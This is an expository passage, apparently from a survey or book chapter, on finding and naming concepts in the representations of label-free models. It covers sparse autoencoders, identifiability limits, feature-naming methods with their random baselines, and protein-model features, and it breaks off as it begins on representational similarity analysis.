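Clustering is the simplest method. The common *k-means* algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, say 1,000, at random places in the representation space. It assigns each photograph to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its photographs, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Every photograph ends up in exactly one cluster, which is a serious restriction. A picture of a dog on a sofa can go in a cluster for dogs, for sofas, or for dogs on sofas, but it can't belong to both "dog" and "sofa".

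Matrix factorisation, which McGrath and colleagues tried on AlphaZero, removes this restriction by writing each representation as a sum of several patterns. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does the same with a much larger dictionary of patterns, only a few of which are active for any one input. SAEs are motivated by the *superposition hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features slightly overlapping directions. The overlaps cause little interference when few features are active at once.

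An SAE is itself a small neural network. Its *encoder* turns a representation $\mathbf{z}$ into a code $\mathbf{a}$, and its *decoder* tries to rebuild the representation from the code:

$$\mathbf{a} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{z}} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{c}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $\mathbf{D}$ is a direction in the model's representation space and counts as one feature, and the matching entry of $\mathbf{a}$ is that feature's strength. Training adjusts $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{D}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ to minimise, on average over many inputs,

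$$\lVert \mathbf{z} - \hat{\mathbf{z}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss and the second is the sparsity penalty. The columns of $\mathbf{D}$ must have length 1. Otherwise training could halve every entry of $\mathbf{a}$ and double every column of $\mathbf{D}$, which would halve the penalty without making the code any sparser.

Take a representation with only two dimensions, $\mathbf{z} = (3, 4)$, and a dictionary of three features with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $\mathbf{c} = 0$, and suppose training has produced this encoder:

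- $a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$
- $a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - 2z_1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2) = 0$
- $a_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.6z_1 + 0.8z_2 - 0.5) = 4.5$

The decoder returns $4.5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6)$. The squared error is $0.3^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.25$ and the penalty is 4.5, so the loss is 4.75. The codes $(3, 4, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 5)$ would both rebuild the representation perfectly, but their losses would be higher, at 7 and 5. The penalty therefore makes active features slightly too weak, an effect known as shrinkage.

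Suppose the first direction represents "dog" and the second represents "lawn". The third then represents "dog on a lawn", and the penalty is lower for this one compound feature than for the two simple ones. A real SAE would learn such a feature only if the combination were common enough in training to justify a place in the dictionary. But nothing in the loss favours the simple concepts people would probably choose.

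Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, often between 8 and 32 times the number of dimensions, and how the SAE enforces sparsity. A popular alternative, *TopK*, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of the code, which avoids shrinkage. *BatchTopK* applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. *JumpReLU* sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.

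### What takes the place of labels

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can recover the factors behind arbitrary data from the data alone. Imagine a program that draws discs of varying colour $c$ and size $s$, where both are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1). Define their scaled sum and difference:

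$$u = \frac{c + s}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{c - s}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Each of these has mean 0 and variance $(1 + 1)/2 = 1$. Their covariance is $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so $u$ and $v$ are also independent standard normal variables. We can recover the original variables exactly, since $c = (u + v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $s = (u - v)/\sqrt{2}$. A second program could therefore draw $u$ and $v$ at random, convert them to a colour and a size, and produce exactly the same distribution of pictures as the first.

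Most people would say that colour and size are the real factors and that $u$ and $v$ are odd mixtures, since a disc with a higher $u$ and the same $v$ is both redder and larger. But a method trained only on the pictures can't determine which program drew them, and whichever pair of factors it learns to separate, it mixes the other pair. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that this result holds even with infinite data, where a simple classifier trained on labels would get the answer right.

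The example uses normal variables because the algebra is easy, but the theorem applies to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to remix such factors so that every new factor depends on every old one and the distribution stays the same.

The theorem only rules out a method that works on all data. Real data may have structure that favours one description, and a method that assumes the right kind of structure can use it. Sparsity is one example. Suppose the two factors are "contains a dog" and "contains a lawn", and most pictures contain neither. A picture with only a dog has the code $(1, 0)$. The same remixing turns this into $(0.71, 0.71)$, which has two active numbers instead of one and a sum of 1.41 instead of 1. If dogs and lawns seldom appear together, a sparsity penalty will therefore pick out the original pair. It can't do the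 same for colour and size, because every disc has some colour and some size.

Locatello and colleagues also tested how well such assumptions work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known underlying factors, using six methods designed to give each factor its own number. They ran each method at six strengths and with 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The seed and strength seemed to matter more than the method. They also found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on other data. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep human categories out, because a label-free method may well produce the right factors on some runs, but using them requires a way to identify those runs.

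### Each SAE suits a particular geometry

SAEs face the same problem. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that the common types differ mainly in one step of the encoder. After multiplying the representation by $\mathbf{W}$ and adding $\mathbf{b}$, the encoder has a list of numbers $\mathbf{v}$. It then replaces $\mathbf{v}$ with the nearest point in some permitted set $\mathcal{S}$:

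$$\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}(\mathbf{v}) = \underset{\boldsymbol{\pi} \in \mathcal{S}}{\arg\min}\, \lVert \boldsymbol{\pi} - \mathbf{v} \rVert^2.$$

For a ReLU SAE, $\mathcal{S}$ contains every list without negative numbers. For TopK, the list must also have at most $k$ entries above zero. JumpReLU combines the ReLU set with a second projection that switches each feature on or off.

The permitted set determines which inputs can activate a feature. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, as in a linear probe. A single feature can therefore match a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. With TopK, only the $k$ features with the largest values are active, so the region where a feature is active can have a more flexible shape. However, TopK SAEs work best when concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of features, and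 real concepts may not meet these conditions. In language models, for example, the days of the week take up two dimensions, while other concepts take up only one.

Hindupur and colleagues built a fourth type, SpaDE, on different assumptions. Each feature has a prototype, a point in the representation space, and the encoder uses the input's distance from each prototype. The permitted set contains all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. As a result, features respond to particular neighbourhoods, and different inputs can use different numbers of features.

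The team first compared the four types on artificial two-dimensional clusters, each representing a concept. They scored each feature by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of inputs activating the feature that belong to the concept with the share of the concept's members that activate the feature. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but never exceeded 0.5 on one that no straight line could separate. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. SpaDE reached 1 on both, but it also split one cluster in two.

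A second test used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK could account for 80% of the variation within a cluster only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other types adjusted how many features they used and accounted for more than 80% of the variation for nearly all clusters and settings.

The team then trained all four types of SAE, each with only 200 features, on DINOv2 representations of images from Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with about 1,500 pictures each. SpaDE's features matched the classes best, with perfect matches for tench (a fish), English springer, French horn and gas pump. The F1 scores of ReLU and JumpReLU varied from class to class, which suggests that some classes are easier than others to separate from the rest with a flat boundary. SpaDE also had features for the foreground and background and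 for parts of things, such as hands, fish fins and dogs' ears.

DINOv2 and the SAEs both learned without labels, so a feature that picks out every French horn in the set and nothing else is impressive. But people had limited the pictures to ten very different classes, which makes features more likely to match classes. The F1 score measures how well features match ImageNet's categories, so it can show that SpaDE is better at finding those categories, but not that it is better at finding DINOv2's own categories.

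Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, studied how several features can jointly represent a concept. They treat a concept as a set of examples and count an input as a member only if all the chosen features are active. Each ReLU feature has a flat boundary, and several boundaries can enclose a region that a single boundary can't. The enclosed region is always *convex*, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. If the representation of a wolf lies on the line between those of two dogs, no combination of ReLU features can include both dogs and leave out the wolf.

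On DINOv3's representations of Imagenette, the best single feature for tench in one ReLU SAE had an F1 of 0.446, while the best combination of five features reached 0.768. Of the 15 concepts tested (ten Imagenette classes and five Yelp star ratings), 13 got their best ReLU score from a combination, but 12 got their best score overall from a single TopK feature. The kind of SAE therefore partly determines whether a concept such as tench looks like one feature or a combination.

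In another experiment, the team left the tench pictures out of the SAE's training data. Combinations of features learned from the other nine classes could still partly detect tench, which suggests that an SAE's features can describe a category missing from its training pictures. These features may not capture anything about fish, however, since features for hands or faces could detect a tench picture by the angler holding the fish.

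### Concepts that curve

An SAE's basic unit is a direction, but some concepts seem to have other shapes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, on sentences that differed only in one gradually changing variable, such as the day of the week, the temperature or a colour. The representations formed curves and curved surfaces. The days lay in a circle, and the colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When the team moved a representation along such a curve, from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly, so the shape seems to affect what the model does. This model was trained on human text, but SAEs would have the same difficulty with a vision model that represented, say, the angle of a dog's head as a circle.

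An SAE can represent a circle in different ways. A few features can span the plane that contains it, with their strengths changing smoothly as the input moves around the circle, or each feature can cover a short arc, so that for days of the week, one is active for Wednesday and another for Thursday. Bhalla and colleagues found a messy mixture of the two. To reconstruct a curve well, SAEs needed many more features than the curve had dimensions, and many of the features overlapped. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. Someone who looked at one of these features alone would probably not guess that it was part of a representation of time.

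The team therefore looked for groups of features by fitting an *Ising model*, which physicists developed for interacting magnets. Let $s_i$ be +1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The probability of a whole pattern of activity is then

$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Bigr).$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. Strong couplings of either sign are evidence that two features belong to the same concept. For example, a Wednesday feature and a Thursday feature may rarely be active together because they cover neighbouring parts of one circle. Comparing feature directions, a common way to find related features, failed to recover the groups the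 team already knew about.

With this method, the team recovered temperature, colour and political bias without labels. They also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracked degrees of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing.

### Testing SAEs against random features

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it rebuilds the representations and how easily people or language models can describe its features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether good scores on these measures mean that an SAE has found the right features.

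They began with artificial data for which they knew the answer. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each input from about 20 of them. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 features and used the correct average number of active ones. When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types in the test accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the true features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 had a close match, with a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

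In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAE types now accounted for 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If the same holds for vision models, an SAE could miss most of the rare concepts in DINO and still score well on reconstruction. The lack of a "pangolin" feature would then be very weak evidence that DINO has no such concept.

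Nobody knows the true features of real representations, so the team compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn much less. They used Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, with dictionaries of 73,728 features, and repeated the tests on another Gemma layer and on Llama 3 8B. The *frozen decoder* kept its random feature directions fixed throughout training. The *frozen encoder* fixed the random weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, feature directions started at random and could move only as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

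The soft-frozen SAE came close to the ordinary SAE on every measure. For JumpReLU, it accounted for 79% of the variation, compared with 85%. For BatchTopK, its features averaged 0.88 on a score of how well a language model could describe them, compared with 0.90. It matched or beat the ordinary SAE in a test of *causal editing*, in which the team changed features to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

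However, these near-ties are less damaging than they look, because soft-frozen features can still learn a great deal. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given target, and turning it 37 degrees towards the target raises their cosine similarity from about 0 to about 0.6.

The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and their gaps are mostly larger. They accounted for only 58% and 60% of the variation. On causal editing, the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 for BatchTopK and the frozen encoder scored 0.63, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. Training seems to improve the features on these measures.

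The exception is a test that picks the single feature that best predicts a human label, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. At one sparsity setting, the BatchTopK SAE with entirely random directions scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary one, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a human category by chance. This matters for claims about label-free models, because researchers often show that an SAE has found a concept such as "dog" by choosing the feature that best matches it. A high score means little unless it is compared with the score of the best match in a random dictionary of the same size. Korznikov and colleagues tested only language models, so the gaps may differ in size for DINO, but choosing the best of many features raises the same problem.

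### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Two SAEs trained on the same representations often find different features, which is evidence against treating those features as the model's own units. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when only the random seed changes. Common features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary. Broad groups of related features may be more stable than the individual features in them.

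The size of the dictionary also affects which features are found. In a larger dictionary, one feature may *split* into several. The survey's example is a feature for the word "bank" that divides into investment banks and river banks. A related problem is *absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases of a general one. A feature for words that start with "s" may stay inactive for "short" because a separate "short" feature covers it. In a vision model, a small dictionary might have a "dog" feature, while a larger one might have features for several breeds and a "dog" feature that is inactive for poodles. The model's representations would be the same in both cases, but whether it appeared to have the concept "dog" would depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

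SAEs trained from different seeds may learn different features because most features are artefacts of training. Bhalla and colleagues offer a more charitable explanation. If a concept is a circle, it can be cut into arcs in many equally good ways, and each seed may lead to a different one. The individual features would then differ between dictionaries even though they described the same circle. If so, agreement between seeds should rise sharply when we compare groups of features instead of single ones. The survey's remark about broad groups is consistent with this, but doesn't include the size of the improvement. The explanation works less well for the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, where every true feature was a single straight direction and three of the four SAE types still missed nearly all of them.

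### Searching for relations

As a middle course between labelling a concept and searching for whatever features turn up, researchers can specify how the concept behaves without specifying which inputs it applies to. Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team of six on the forum LessWrong, described a general version of this method, in which researchers write down relations the concept should satisfy, turn them into a loss function, and search the model's representations for a feature that makes the loss small.

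Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt (2022) looked for a feature that represents truth in language models. They searched for one that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values, with each value close to either true or false. The search used no information about which statements were true, but the feature it found correlated fairly well with the truth.

Other examples suit models trained without text. In a network that predicts how a physical system will change, we could look for a quantity that stays constant over time within each system but differs between systems. Energy and momentum fit this description, so we could search for them without knowing their values. In a network that plays a video game, we could look for a number that equals the highest value among the available next steps, which would suggest that the network compares its options. In chess, this would be a value for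 the current position that equals the value of the best position the player can move to. Hänni's team hadn't run these experiments when he wrote, so the examples illustrate the approach but aren't evidence that it works.

The main difficulty is that relations seldom pick out a single concept. A feature that only detected the word "not" would satisfy both relations for truth, since it would take one extreme value for a statement and the other for its negation. If energy and momentum both stay constant, so does any weighted sum of them. This is the same ambiguity as with colour and size. Hänni himself asks whether such a search would return mixtures of the familiar quantities. He also notes that the standard rules for rational preferences hold for the average of any quantity, so a search for "what the model prefers" could return something the model only tracks.

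Relation-based search doesn't require human labels, but it still depends on a human hypothesis about how a concept behaves, so it is most useful when we know what a concept does but not how a model applies it. For example, it could reveal that a physics model's version of energy differs from ours in unusual cases, which a probe trained on our values for energy would tend to hide. It wouldn't find a quantity whose behaviour nobody had thought to describe.

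### How far this lowers circularity

Defenders of unsupervised methods can fairly reply that geometric assumptions, such as "few features are active at once" or "members of a concept lie close together", don't specify any human category like dogs. These assumptions also allow results that nobody expected, including the group for scientific uncertainty.

In another example, Zhang and colleagues searched 36 SAEs of Gemma-2-2B for features that covered the words and word fragments beginning with each letter. The best candidate matched its letter closely in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b" was also active for "getBean" and "listBox", and these features generally seemed to track something like "this letter near the start". A probe for "begins with b" would have measured how well it could read that human concept, without revealing this similar concept. These examples come from language models,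 whose training text is full of human concepts, but the method could also reveal unexpected concepts in a model trained without labels.

Unsupervised discovery therefore removes most of the circularity from the hypotheses searched, but it does much less to keep human categories out of the other three steps. People still choose the images, and an SAE trained on ten ImageNet classes is unlikely to find groupings that cut across those classes. People also have to interpret the features, and researchers often judge the results by how well they match human labels, as in both studies of DINO models.

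Human categories can also influence the results through the choice of method. If a team trains four types of SAE and keeps the one whose features best match ImageNet's classes, it has used human labels to choose the geometry, even though no label entered the training. Choosing a dictionary size because its features look sensible has a similar effect. Locatello and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is hard to avoid, since they couldn't identify their good models without labels. A team could instead choose the type and size by reconstruction loss and agreement between seeds, and look at the labels only afterwards. But on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, reconstruction was a poor guide to which SAE had found the true features.

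## Naming features after they are found

A sparse autoencoder trained on a vision model produces thousands of numbered but unnamed features. Before anyone can claim that feature 812 is a human concept, someone has to look at the pictures that activate it and describe what they have in common. This step reintroduces human categories, even though the search for features may have used none. Suppose feature 812 is strongly active for dogs on grass, less active for dogs on sand, and weakly active for some sheep. Researchers have three common ways of naming such a feature, and all three could easily produce the name "dog".

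### Matching units to a labelled image set

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming of single units in image-recognition networks. They merged several hand-labelled image collections into one, Broden, with 1,197 concepts that each correspond to an English word. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so a pixel on a black cat's left front leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". The procedure has five steps:

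1. Run all the Broden images through the network and record the unit's activation at every location.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of locations.
3. Scale each activation map up to the size of the image and mark the region above the threshold, $U$.
4. Compare $U$ with the region $C$ that people labelled with a given concept, by dividing the shared area by the combined area, each added up across the images:

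$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area}(U \cap C)}{\text{area}(U \cup C)}.$$

5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest score, as long as that score is above 0.04.

Freiesleben finds the results unimpressive. Even the best units shown as examples overlap with their concept by at most 30%, few units pass the 4% cut-off, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The low overlaps result partly from step 2. If dogs cover 2% of the image area, a unit that responds only to dogs marks at most a quarter of that area, so it can't score above 0.25. But the cut-off is very lenient. With dogs still covering 2%, a unit would pass the cut-off for "dog" if 20% of its marked region fell on dogs and the rest on grass and sheep, and it would be named "dog" unless another concept scored higher.

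The method can also assign only names from Broden's list. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score poorly if it matches a concept people understand but Broden lacks. *CoSy* (2024) likewise describes the method as limited to its labelled dataset. Some units also seem to respond to more than their names suggest. In one network, a unit responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both jets and white ellipsoids.

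*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) applied network dissection to 12 self-supervised networks, trained on tasks such as reassembling scrambled images or adding colour to grey photographs. The networks had many units for textures but relatively few for objects, which might suggest that networks trained without labels mostly lacked object concepts.

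Another of their experiments casts doubt on that conclusion. They took a layer of a network trained on labelled scenes and applied a random rotation, which mixes the units but keeps all the information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. When they retrained the later layers, accuracy was nearly the same with the rotated representation (51.7%) as with the unrotated one (51.9%). The self-supervised networks may therefore have represented objects across several units, which this method would miss. Later label-free models do have some features that match objects closely, such as the French horn feature that Hindupur and colleagues found in DINOv2.

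### Naming the top examples

The older approach is to show people the image patches that activate a unit most strongly and ask what they have in common. Zhou and colleagues used descriptions of each unit from three independent raters. They kept the most common description or, if the raters disagreed, the most confident rater's. Confidence is a poor tie-breaker if people can be confident in wrong descriptions. Other raters then judged whether each phrase described most of the top patches. For the last convolutional layer of the scene network, they accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the automatic names. For the first layer, they accepted 82% and 37%.

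Because the raters saw only the top patches, their judgments can't show whether a name also fits weaker activations. Zhou and colleagues found, for example, that the top patches for one direction in the rotated layer consistently showed heads, but the overlap score across the whole dataset was less consistent with the name "head". For feature 812, the top patches would all be dogs on grass, so most people would probably write "dog" and some might add "on a lawn", but nobody would write "sheep".

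### Explanations written by a language model

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 both to name all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model, and to check the results. GPT-4 read text excerpts with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each *token* (a word or word fragment), and the score measured how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8.

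*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced this with yes-or-no tests that need less computation. In *detection*, a language model uses the explanation to predict which texts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it uses the explanation to predict whether the feature activates on the marked tokens in a text. Fuzzing scores agreed fairly well with human ratings of the same explanations (rank correlation 0.69).

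The same approach works for pictures if the explainer can handle both images and text. Either way, the explainer learned from human language, so it will favour groupings that are easy to put into words. If one model both writes and checks the explanations, as in some of these studies, it may also make the same mistakes in both steps.

### Testing the name "dog"

Whether "dog" is a good name for feature 812 depends on which pictures we test it on. In this invented example, the feature is active in 100 pictures. The strongest 40 activations are for dogs on grass, the next 30 for dogs on sand and the weakest 30 for sheep. We test two names on equal numbers of pictures where the feature is active and pictures where it is inactive, so guessing would be right half the time.

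| Test pictures | "Dog" | "Dog or sheep on open ground" |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest, and 20 random inactive pictures with no dogs or sheep | 100% | 100% |
| All 100 active, and 100 random inactive pictures, 2 of them dogs on sofas | 84% | 100% |
| All 100 active, and 100 near misses: 50 dogs indoors, 30 empty lawns and beaches, 20 sheep on grass that don't activate the feature | 60% | 90% |

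The name "dog" gets a perfect score on the first test. The second test shows that the feature also responds to sheep, but few random pictures contain a dog, so only the near misses show that the feature is inactive for dogs indoors. They also show that the longer name is slightly wrong, because it covers 20 sheep that don't activate the feature. Perhaps the feature requires a single animal close to the camera, which we could test with more pictures.

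Paulo and colleagues found the same problem in a real feature. When the explainer saw only the strongest examples, it described the feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it saw examples from the whole range of strengths, it added cushions, zones, "buff" and the television character Buffy. Tested across the whole range, the first explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the second scored 0.95 and 0.93. A wider sample can also make an explanation worse. For a feature about food and leftovers, the explainer found the pattern in the top examples (0.89 on both tests) but missed it in the wider sample (0.57 and 0.54).

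They also explain that random negatives are too easy because most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random text rarely contains the right word, let alone the right word in the wrong context. They suggest taking near misses from features with similar directions, and cite earlier work in which many explanations couldn't distinguish a feature from its neighbours. OpenAI similarly got better scores by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its explanation.

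It is reasonable to take the sheep less seriously when judging the label "dog", because their activations are weak and could be noise. If the average activation is 10 for dogs on grass, 5 for dogs on sand and 2 for sheep, then dogs account for only 70% of the active pictures but 90% of the total activation. The label still fails for dogs indoors, where it predicts a strong activation and the feature has none.

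The best defence of naming is that a name can fail in this way. "Dog" is a human category, but giving feature 812 that name is also a hypothesis about how it will respond to pictures nobody has checked yet. People choose the hypothesis, but whether it holds depends on the model's activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. A name can meet that standard if researchers test it on cases that could refute it, but not if they test it only on the pictures that suggested it.

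Even if a feature's name passes, we may learn little from it about what the feature does in the model. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 90 SAEs from three language models. It scored each SAE on how well a language model could explain its features, and on how well amplifying those features steered output towards the intended concept. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was about 0.30, so in roughly 65% of pairs, the SAE with the better explanations was also better for steering. The relationship disappeared after the researchers selected the features with the largest effects on next-token predictions.

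### Good scores from random networks

A well-tested name also doesn't show that training produced the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on several layers of five versions of each model. The versions differ in their weights and embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens.

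| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | As trained | As trained |
| Step 0 | Original random start | Original random start |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, matched to the trained mean and variance | Random, matched to the trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | As trained | Random, matched to the trained mean and variance |
| Control | New random noise every time a token occurs | As trained |

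Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE and used a version of Llama 3.1 70B to write and test the explanations. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control's scores were close to chance. Detection gave similar results. The similarity held in many settings but not all, as the random versions of the smallest model did relatively worse. Measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt the representations were also often similar between the trained and random versions.

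The control suggests that an SAE can find a feature for "small" in a random network because the word has the same embedding every time it occurs, and the later layers don't destroy that regularity. The description "adjectives describing size" will then predict the feature fairly well, even though the network has learned nothing. In the control, "small" has a different vector each time, so the SAE has no consistent pattern to find.

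The explanations can make such features look much more abstract than they are. In one random network, the explainer described a feature as "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". But the feature was active on the token "Stark" in all of its top examples, which mentioned Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark.

To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, while in the random models it tended to stay low. Some features of the trained models were active for many tokens and still had accurate explanations. In the random models, features with a wider spread generally had worse explanations.

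The study therefore shows that a high average explanation score doesn't establish that a model has learned interesting concepts. Trained models may still have such concepts, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim SAEs fail to capture what training adds. Paulo and colleagues had reported a large gap in median fuzzing scores, about 0.76 for trained SAEs and 0.55 for random ones, but they hadn't randomised the language model. Together, the results suggest that much of the score comes from training the SAE on regular data, whether or not the underlying model has learned anything.

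Pythia is a language model, so the lesson for label-free models is about the method. An untrained vision network passes on colour and brightness rather than tokens, so features for "green" or "dark" might also get good scores. The size of the effect could be quite different, though. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because rare words correspond to concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare. An explanation score for DINO would therefore need its own untrained baseline.

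### Features without names

Many features never get a name that passes. OpenAI suggests that some neurons represent several concepts at once, while others may represent single concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. The second possibility is more interesting for label-free models, and protein models are a good place to look for such concepts because their training data is neither text nor photographs. ESM-2, for example, learns from protein sequences alone. During training, it predicts hidden amino acids, about 15% of a sequence, from the rest (*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, 2026).

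Researchers usually name the features by matching them to Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins with expert annotations. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), features from a version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters matched 233 of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts at an F1 above 0.5. Features from a version with 8 million parameters matched 72 or 95, depending on the type of SAE. But the better SAE had 2,677 matches between a feature and a concept, so at most 13% of its 20,480 features matched any concept.

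*RumiFold* (2026) reports a similar share, 13.7%, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. RumiFold isn't label-free, because it builds on a language model and had also trained on Gene Ontology, a human classification of what proteins do. In both studies, more than 85% of the features have no match. These unmatched features could be noise, known properties missing from the annotations, or concepts that biologists don't have.

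Noise is the easiest to test for. A feature is more likely to be real if it turns up again in an SAE trained from a different seed, and if removing it changes the model's predictions in a consistent way. *RumiFold* reports no such removal tests. A feature that doesn't recur may still be real, because two SAEs may divide the same circle into different arcs. Another check is to look for the same features in an untrained model. In a protein model with random weights, *InterPLM* (2024) found no features for Swiss-Prot concepts but hundreds for single amino acids, which are the equivalent of "Stark" in Pythia. Matching features to biological annotations therefore distinguished trained from random networks, which free-form explanations of language models often failed to do.

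Missing annotations make the label scores in *RumiFold* lower bounds. The paper counts a protein without a given annotation as a negative, so a feature's score drops when it correctly detects a property that nobody has recorded. Experts can examine the unmatched cases, as they did in *InterPLM*, where a group of features with no Swiss-Prot match turned out to respond to glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Researchers could also hide some known annotations and count how many of the apparent errors are proteins whose annotations were hidden. This would give a rough estimate of how many of the remaining apparent errors are real discoveries.

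Before concluding that a feature represents an unfamiliar concept, we should also check whether we can describe it in familiar terms. Feature 812 has no one-word name, but a combination of ordinary words describes most of it, and Laina and colleagues' reverse probes can search for such combinations. Other features are easier to describe by their effects on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that made a language model produce words about reputation, although no simple description covered the texts that activated it. In a chess network, a feature that activates on positions with no apparent pattern might consistently favour one kind of move.

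If a feature recurs, affects the model's predictions and fits none of these descriptions, it is reasonable to guess that it represents an unfamiliar concept. But the only evidence at that point is that several searches failed, and a better explainer might still find a description that fits. For a protein feature, biologists could look for positive evidence by measuring the proteins that activate it and checking whether they share an uncatalogued shape or chemical behaviour. For a feature of photographs, the closest equivalent is to show people examples and test whether they can learn to predict which new pictures will activate it.

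## Comparing similarity structure with human judgments

Researchers can compare which pictures a model represents as similar with which ones people judge to be similar, without listing concepts or describing features. Over hundreds of objects, such comparisons test whether the model has human-like concepts, where a concept is a position in a structure of similarities. The result depends heavily on the choice of pictures and on whether researchers adjust the model to human judgments before comparing.

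### From activations to a rank correlation

People don't come with 768 numbers that we could line up with a model's 768 activations. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which neuroscientists have used since 2008, gets around this by comparing the distances between pictures. It has four steps:

1. Run each picture through the frozen model and store its activations.
2. Calculate a dissimilarity for every pair of pictures, such as the Euclidean distance between their activations, or 1 minus the correlation between them.
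3. Collect dissimilarities for the same pairs from people, for example by having them arrange the pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together.
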